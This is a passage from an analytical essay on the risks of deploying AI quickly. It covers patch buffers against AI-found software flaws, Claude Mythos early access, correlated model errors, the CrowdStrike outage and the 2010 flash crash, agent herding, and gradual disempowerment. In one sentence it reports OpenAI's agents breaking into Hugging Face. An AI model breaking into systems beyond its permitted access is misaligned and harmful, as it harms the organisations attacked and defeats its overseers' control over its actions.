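share still exposed = 2^(−(B − P)/H)

The table uses a P of three months. The four- and seven-month buffers are the ends of AISI's range, but the values of P and H are only illustrative.

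| Buffer (B) | Exposed if half install each month | Exposed if half install every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 79% |
| 7 months | 6% | 40% |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 13% |
| 24 months | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how much exposure people can tolerate. If 6% of online shops were exposed, there would be more fraud, but if 6% of power stations were exposed, attackers might be able to black out a region. Getting exposure down to 1% would take a buffer of almost ten months if installation is fast and 23 months if it is slow.

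In the same calculation, if faster development halved the buffer from seven months to three and a half, exposure among the fast installers would rise from 6% to 71%. If AI also halved the time needed for repairs, exposure would be 25%. It would return to 6% only if installation sped up as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favourable result depends on this balanced acceleration. AI can clearly help to find flaws and write repairs. It is less clear that it can speed up installation, which may require a hospital, for example, to restart machines its patients depend on.

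The formula overstates how well defenders can do in one respect, because it assumes that every organisation eventually installs the repair. Systems running unsupported software may never get one.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in April 2026 by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, the company gave the model to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them $100 million in free use and promised to report on progress after 90 days. Anthropic said it had already used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

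Independent tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable. The version partners received completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, a task AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may exaggerate what the model could do against a well-defended company. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

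It is harder to tell how much safer the programme made anyone. Finding thousands of flaws protects nobody until the software's owners fix them and its users install the fixes. The PHP flaws, which were in some of the most widely used software in the world, also remained after six months of early access. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004.

The buffer may have been shorter than Anthropic expected. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months. A security executive quoted there said no open model was close to Mythos at building exploits. By October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold. If he is right, the buffer lasted about five months.

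In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". Lambert used GLM-5.3 to test such warnings. More than a month after Z.ai published the new model's weights, he saw little public evidence of greater harm, and he argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after Black October, he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, turbulent period and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it.

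His test is valuable because few people check such predictions. But some attacks take months to discover, so a quiet first month proves little. Defenders had also been preparing since April by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. If GLM-5.3 did little damage, that might be because the buffer worked, in which case publishing Mythos in April could have gone much worse.

### Laws and public institutions

Public institutions usually move more slowly than software companies. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published British evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. England banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2007. Other measures came in between, but Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act even after people widely understood the harm. They expect AI to be harder to respond to in one respect, because its role in causing harm is often indirect.

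Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, were originally due to begin in August 2026. Less than a week before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At AISI's doubling rate, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about tenfold in the 16 months to December 2027. Most of the postponed duties have little to do with cyberattacks or pandemics, so the delay is better evidence of how slow regulation is than of lost protection against catastrophe.

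Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need. European authorities took websites offline within hours of the PHP announcement, and the US government imposed and then lifted an export-control directive on newer versions of Mythos within a few months of the model's debut. But speed doesn't guarantee that the rules cover the right things. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

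### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case that societies have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from using them. A laboratory may produce a better model every few months, but hospitals and banks can't hand over important decisions that quickly. They first have to redesign their work, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the plants around them.

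On this view, slow adoption offers some protection. Organisations adopt AI more slowly where failure would be more serious, so mistakes tend to appear while AI still makes few important decisions. Anyone who judges the danger by how fast models are released will therefore overestimate it. The adoption figures fit this argument well, since three-quarters of US firms still reported no recent use of AI in November 2026.

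Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm, to restrictions on who may have powerful models. A model drafting an email lacks the information to tell a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud later. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, which makes a failure at any one of them more serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a recent essay from the same camp, accepts that AI creates risks of misuse but argues that extraordinary interventions need an especially strong justification. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although it could rely on controlling a physical material, enriched uranium. Toner's point about falling costs suggests that controls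 on a fixed AI capability would have nothing comparable to rely on for long.

This argument is strong for accidents in hospitals, banks and government offices but weaker for attacks, because attackers don't need a regulator's approval and can keep trying after many failures. The AI safety advocate Henry Papadatos told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, whereas a hospital can't. Slow diffusion reduces the risk of accidents but increases the risk from attacks, because the caution that keeps a hospital from trusting an unproven AI system can also make it slow to install a patch.

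AI laboratories are also an exception, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it, without waiting for customers to reorganise.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that AI also speeds up protection. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had applied formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check whether a program meets its requirements, to more than 100 open-source software libraries. Sundararajan reports that the method found bugs that had survived trillions of ordinary test runs. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so formal verification could remove whole classes of flaw rather than one flaw at a time.

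The people closest to the work are less hopeful about the internet as a whole. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote during Black October that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Sam Altman no longer thought that people could fix all the bugs. Both work for companies that sell AI for defence, which gives them some interest in making the problem seem urgent, but also an interest in promising that their products could solve it.

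Defence can keep pace with AI where one company can update everyone's software at once, but it falls behind where thousands of owners each have to install the repair. In the same week as the PHP flaws, an Indian company's weak encryption keys left websites open to impersonation. The major browser makers could block the keys centrally for all their users, while many Linux systems stayed exposed until their owners installed an update. Central updates also carry a risk, because a faulty one reaches every user at once.

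## Shared models and interacting agents

When thousands of organisations build on the same few AI models, a fault in one model becomes a fault in every system that uses it, just as a faulty software update can break every user's computer at once. Systems can also fail by interacting, when each responds sensibly to the others but together they produce a result nobody wanted. In both cases, harm can grow faster than the number of deployments, even if each system is as reliable as before.

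### When failures share a cause

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 fail on an average day, and the number is between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days. The chance that 50 or more fail on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. If they all depend on one AI model that fails on 1% of days, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

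Both cases average 10 failures a day, but the harm can be very different. Suppose the organisations are hospitals, and those still working can take the patients of up to 100 that fail. Every patient then has somewhere to go if the failures have separate causes, but if they share a cause, all the hospitals fail together on one day in a hundred and nobody can be treated that day.

Most real risks combine separate failures, which affect one organisation, with shared failures, which affect all of them at once. If each organisation has a 0.9% daily chance of a separate failure and there is a 0.1% daily chance of a shared one, all of them fail together about once in 1,000 days. Better training might halve the separate failures without making the shared ones any rarer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents in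 finance. Spare systems, error detection and the ability to undo actions reduce only the separate risk, while reducing the shared risk requires structural changes.

A formula from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, shows how much risk remains as the number of agents grows:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²

N is the number of agents, σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of one agent's error, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. Even a weak correlation therefore makes the bad days much worse. For the 1,000 organisations, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 100 when ρ is 1.

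### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is a security company whose software protects computers at many airlines, banks and hospitals. Early on 19 July 2024, it sent its Windows customers a faulty configuration file. The software was built to read 21 inputs but received only 20, so it tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million machines.

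Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines, because many crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a firm that analyses cloud outages for insurers, put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

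The outage did not become a catastrophe, partly because it affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Mac and Linux computers kept working. The crash destroyed no equipment, and technicians could apply the fix without relying on the broken machines. According to CrowdStrike, over 97% of its Windows installations were back online six days later.

The speed of deployment clearly increased the damage here, separately from the flaw. If CrowdStrike had sent the same faulty file to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases afterwards, though these leave some customers open to attack for longer because security updates reach them later.

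### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

An AI model is more likely to fail by giving a wrong answer than by crashing, and a wrong answer is harder to notice. Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop that one disease can wipe out. Organisations that use different models are safer only if those models make different mistakes.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. They choose in random order, and each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use recruiters, the second firm often gets its own recruiters' first choice, who is a better hire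 on average.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, and that recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each firm's hire is worth 6.21 on average if both use recruiters. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 6.38 and its rival drops to 6.14. The rival then does better by switching too, but that leaves both firms with 6.18, less than they started with.

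That loss is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare there. For catastrophic risk, the incentive in Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is more useful than the size of the loss. Each firm gains by adopting the shared algorithm, so the market may not preserve diversity on its own.

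Firms might still get some diversity by buying from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group it was 60%, against 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

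Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In a simulated market of 20 firms, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview when each firm picked one of the models at random, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller simulation, where firms competed for the same people, applicants who found work did better under a monoculture because the favoured ones could choose among several offers.

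However, two models can give the same wrong answer because the question is hard, not because the models are alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of multiple-choice answers and adjusted for question difficulty. Much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They also found that this adjustment can hide a real monoculture, because questions that expose a weakness shared by every model in the sample just look difficult. They couldn't tell whether the questions were hard or the models shared a weakness.

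The dispute matters more for the remedy than for the size of a joint failure. Organisations that rely on AI for a hard question will be wrong together whether the models err because of the question's difficulty or because of their shared training. But if the difficulty is the cause, buying a different model won't help much. People might also have got the question wrong, in which case AI added less risk than the models' raw agreement suggests.

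In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs of models on ten sets of questions, using a compression program to measure how differently the two models in each pair wrote. After allowing for how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer, they scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that differed most. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the shared errors above chance, but wouldn't eliminate them.

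Copies of one model add very little diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million are equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

An outage at an AI company is easier to insure against than a shared error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, notes that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. That helps when a model stops responding, but a developer won't switch if the model gives a plausible wrong answer, and the backup might give the same one. If one of the largest providers went down, its customers might also overload the others by switching to them.

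### Accidents that no single part explains

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't predict and operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

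Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't help because someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other readings suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more. Each fault was manageable alone. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

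The best-known reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, and encourage staff to report small errors, and on a carrier even the most junior sailor can stop a landing.

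The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, but he found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. A good safety record is also weak evidence that the risk of a once-a-century disaster is low.

The Berkeley research is still relevant to fast deployment because the habits it describes take years to develop. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. A firm that replaces its AI model every few months has much less time to learn how each one fails. Rapid deployment might therefore raise risk even if Perrow was too pessimistic about what organisations can achieve.

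### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US markets lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, then recovered most of it (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). According to the most detailed account, a joint report by the two US market regulators, shares were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

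High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. By 2:41 they were selling to reduce their holdings, often to one another. The same contracts changed hands repeatedly, which raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

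In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Few other buyers were left, and the futures price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The trouble continued in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused because prices were moving so sharply, leaving almost no buyers for some shares. Orders then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a cent and others as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

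The selling program, the high-frequency traders and the pauses at individual firms all worked as designed, which fits Perrow's theory well. People still disagree about the cause. The exchange objected that the large sale was a small part of the day's trading. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing big orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Few people think his orders could have caused the crash in a calmer market.

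### What happens when AI agents interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Groups of people fail in these ways too, but Hammond and colleagues expect networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, because software can copy itself easily, act quickly and exchange data with almost any other software.

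One mechanism is the build-up of small errors. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether it could answer ten factual questions about each article from the new text. It answered about 96% correctly at first and under 60% after eight rewrites, losing roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. Anyone who checked only one rewrite would have thought the process fairly reliable. A newer model would probably do better, and asking for a humorous version encourages a model to drop details.

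Feedback loops can turn small errors into large ones. In the 2010 flash crash, selling raised the trading volume, which led to more selling. AI traders could create a similar loop. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market with 400 agents based on a language model that tends to sell when prices fall. The agents deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%, even though there was no attacker and no agent was faulty.

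Ross and colleagues found that AI traders could also steady a market. They simulated one in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more traders they replaced with language models, the more closely the price followed the true value. They then gave every agent the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market without them. The commentary told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how well the agents followed instructions. But it shows that language models that normally keep prices accurate can distort them when they all read the same false information.

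The largest recent experiment tested for herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, to recommend songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the songs listed either in random order or from most to least popular. The researchers ran eight separate copies of each version with visible counts to see whether the same songs would win every time.

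In an experiment where AI agents recommended songs, listing the most popular songs first meant that the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models. On average, the agents' recommendations moved about four times as far from independent judgement as people's choices had in a similar experiment in 2006, and nine times as far when the songs were in random order. People's choices had drifted back towards the better songs in 15 of 16 groups, but the AI agents showed no consistent correction.

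The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to real songs and could choose how many to try. The agents' task also had no correct answer, and they had no stake in the result. The results varied greatly between models. GPT-5's choices differed from independent judgement about as much as people's did when popular songs came first, while those of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, differed more than eight times as much.

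More capable models generally herded less, meaning they were less swayed by what others had visibly chosen. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in trading decisions. These findings are compatible because models can share errors without ever communicating. Better models might therefore reduce cascades while making common-mode failures more likely.

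Testing agents one at a time would miss much of this. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent's response depended on how many contacts it had, even when the same fraction of them had shared the post. Once the researchers measured this effect, they could predict when a post would spread through a simulated network. So a developer might be able to find some dangerous cascades before deployment, but only by testing agents in conditions like those of the real network.

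### Possible links and actual links

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500.

Most possible pairs of agents never interact. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) examines 39,924 users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. These users could have formed about 797 million pairs, but on average each received comments from only about 14 others. If that average stays the same as the network grows, ten times as many agents would have only ten times as many links.

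Agents that interact don't always influence each other, either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence" on Moltbook, where agents ignored feedback and didn't react to the agents they talked to. The agents recommending songs were much easier to influence. This may be because a popularity count gives an agent a simple reason to copy others, while a comment on a post often doesn't.

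Suppose each agent can pass a failure to 14 others, with a 5% chance of passing it to each. One failure then causes 0.7 more on average, each of those causes another 0.7, and so on, until the spread dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 failures. If each agent has 28 contacts instead, each failure causes 1.4 more on average, and a single failure has about an even chance of spreading through a large part of the network, even though each agent is as reliable as before. The risk rises sharply once the average passes 1, so adding links can raise the risk far more at some times than at others.

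The danger can also be greater than the number of pairs suggests, because a shared price, news feed or list of popular songs connects everyone at once. In the flash crash, traders didn't need to contact each other because they all watched the same price. Some agents also have far more links than others. When Sodano and colleagues removed the 20% of Moltbook users who had commented on the most others, the largest connected group shrank to 15% of its original size. Removing 20% at random left it at 78%. Losing the most connected agents would badly damage a network that people depended on, but disconnecting them could also be an effective way to stop an error from spreading.

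The risks of introducing several AI systems at once compound as they do in the model of transition risk only if the new systems connect to those already running. Nobody has measured how quickly such links are growing across the economy. Most firms still use AI mainly to help their own staff, which creates few links between organisations. Agents that negotiate, trade and buy on behalf of different firms would create many more.

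### What a catastrophe would require

Most recorded failures of these kinds were costly but recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an accident would have to go through several steps to become an existential catastrophe, and that each step needs its own evidence. The failure has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and they then have to fail to recover. CrowdStrike and the flash crash are good evidence that failures can spread quickly, but in both cases people or automatic safeguards stopped the spread, and recovery took days or minutes.

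In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio electric utility failed without the operators noticing, and faults on a few power lines grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days. A similar failure would probably become a catastrophe only if it damaged equipment that takes months to replace, or hit so many regions that none could help the others restart. AI could make that more likely if many grid operators gave the same model direct control of their equipment and had no independent way to check its decisions.

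In finance, exchanges could cancel the strangest trades of the 2010 flash crash because the errors were obvious and only minutes old. A crash that lasted weeks could bankrupt banks and stop payments, and cancelling trades would not undo that damage. Such a crash would be more likely if many banks used similar models to decide when to sell or stop lending. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that existing safeguards focus on human failures and not on those that emerge between agents. Its claim that people's correlated behaviour is always intentional is too strong, since depositors in a bank run act alike without planning to. Central banks already know how to lend during a panic, and that would help whether people or machines had started it.

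Using a variety of models makes it rarer for every organisation to fail at once, but can make smaller failures more common. Suppose the 1,000 organisations divide equally among five models that fail independently, each on 1% of days. At least 200 organisations then fail on about 5% of days, compared with 1% when they all used the same model. But the chance that more than half fail on the same day drops from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. Variety is therefore better if people can cope with 200 failures at once but not with 1,000.

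The benefit disappears quickly if the models' failures are related. If a shared cause makes all five fail together on one day in 1,000, more than half of the organisations will fail on the same day about 100 times as often as that calculation suggests. The evidence on shared errors makes this a serious concern, because models from five different companies may share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend watching for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually, as well as using different models.

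Circuit breakers, which pause a system automatically when it moves too fast, work best when stopping is safe. A five-second pause in futures trading does little harm. Cutting off part of a power grid can save the rest, but it causes a blackout. An aircraft can't pause in mid-air. A badly chosen limit can also create the panic it was meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell by 7%. It closed them on the first day of trading and again three days later, as investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rule that week.

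Military systems could pose the greatest catastrophic risk because they might do irreversible harm within minutes. Two rival states could each deploy an AI system that recommends responses to the other's movements, and each response could look like preparation for an attack. Using different models wouldn't prevent this escalation, and might make it harder for each side to predict the other. No authority can pause both armed forces the way a financial exchange can halt trading. For this to lead to catastrophe, leaders would have to let the systems act without approval, or have so little time that they approved whatever the systems recommended. Building delays for human decisions into both sides' systems before a crisis would reduce this risk more than making either system more accurate.

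## Dependence on AI and the loss of a way back

Leaders who approve whatever an AI system recommends have only formal control. People in companies, ministries and homes could lose control in a similar way, slowly and without a crisis. They would hand over one task at a time, usually for a good reason, and AI might do each task well. But they could end up unable to change course, either because institutions no longer needed their cooperation or because too few people still knew how to work without AI.

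### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also just by being necessary, since a government that starved its workers would soon run short of taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the importance of being necessary because every society so far has needed its people.

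In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because an employer needs their work. If AI could do that work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks, but AI could eventually compete for the new tasks too.

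States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing armies. The paper's example of a state that needs its citizens less is the rentier state, which lives largely on income from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same, and automated police would never refuse an order. The comparison has limits, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

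Culture has depended on human minds to spread its ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out along with their community, which limits how much harm it can do. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would weaken that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that weakness in one system can spread to the others, so we can't rely on a healthy state to correct a failing economy. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but their income would come from a government that no longer depended on them.

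In the milder outcome, people become richer, so economic statistics look excellent even as people's share of influence shrinks. In the extreme one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. Either could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

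### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route to catastrophe. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could wear down society's resilience until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Most writing on existential risk from AI imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

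She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Faked video has made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, and criminals hack networked household devices and combine them into tools for larger attacks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. AI-designed financial products have made markets fragile. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too overwhelmed by crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

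The final shock in this scenario is an attack, so the scenario as a whole isn't an example of harm without an attacker. But a solar storm could also cut the power, and dependence on AI affects whether people can recover from a blackout, whatever its cause. Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, doesn't require a shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but the same connections also helped countries share research and vaccines, so it is poor evidence that the world couldn't recover from such a crisis.

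### Whether slow adoption ends in the same place

Neither paper settles whether pace matters. Under the accumulative hypothesis, that depends on whether resilience recovers. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, each disruption removes five, and repairs can restore up to ten a year. Two disruptions a year do no lasting damage, but three a year exhaust its resilience in 20 years, and four a year do so in ten. Without repairs, 20 disruptions exhaust it at any pace.

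Kulveit and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Firms that employ people must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. If AI is deployed faster than laws are updated, this difference gives firms an extra reason to replace staff. People also need time to learn how to handle new kinds of manipulation, as they slowly learned to handle spam and online radicalisation.

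Skills can start to disappear before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist, and a hospital with the same expectation may cut its training posts. The resulting shortage makes AI more necessary. This effect depends on how fast people think AI will advance, so exaggerated forecasts could cause some of the damage by themselves.

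The case that pace doesn't matter rests on incentives. If firms that rely on AI can undercut firms that employ people, they will eventually win whether the change takes five years or 50. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more money they cost firms, the harder firms will try to get around them. Countries that hold back could also lose ground to those that don't. If this is right, the slow diffusion that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor would only postpone people's loss of influence.

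A gradual start could mislead workers and governments who watch wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Adopting AI more slowly helps most when faults are discovered early. Suppose hospitals that adopt an AI system stop training people to do the same work unaided, and 5% of the people who can do it leave each year. If every hospital adopts the system at once, 60% of those people will be left after ten years. If a tenth of the hospitals adopt it each year, an average of 76% will be left, and the latest adopters will still have nearly all of theirs. If someone discovers a serious fault in year ten, the slower rollout therefore leaves many more people to do the work and teach others. But if the fault stays hidden for 50 years, the figures are 8% and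 10%, so the slower rollout makes almost no difference.

Slow adoption is therefore useful if people find the problems in time or use the delay to change the incentives. People can also protect their fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and equipment needed to work without AI. Technicians could repair computers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage because they still knew how and had access to the machines. A hospital could keep that ability for AI by having its doctors work unaided on some days. Maintaining this capacity looks wasteful in years without a major failure, so a competitive market tends to discourage it at any pace of adoption. Fallback capacity would do little about gradual disempowerment, where AI keeps working and people lose influence because it works so well.

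### What has happened to doctors' skills

The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the video.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31%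 lower.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign procedures to the two periods. The patients might have differed, for example if doctors tended to use AI on those most likely to have adenomas and left the rest for unassisted procedures. Seasonal changes or an unrelated trend could also have contributed, and three months is a short time. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI.

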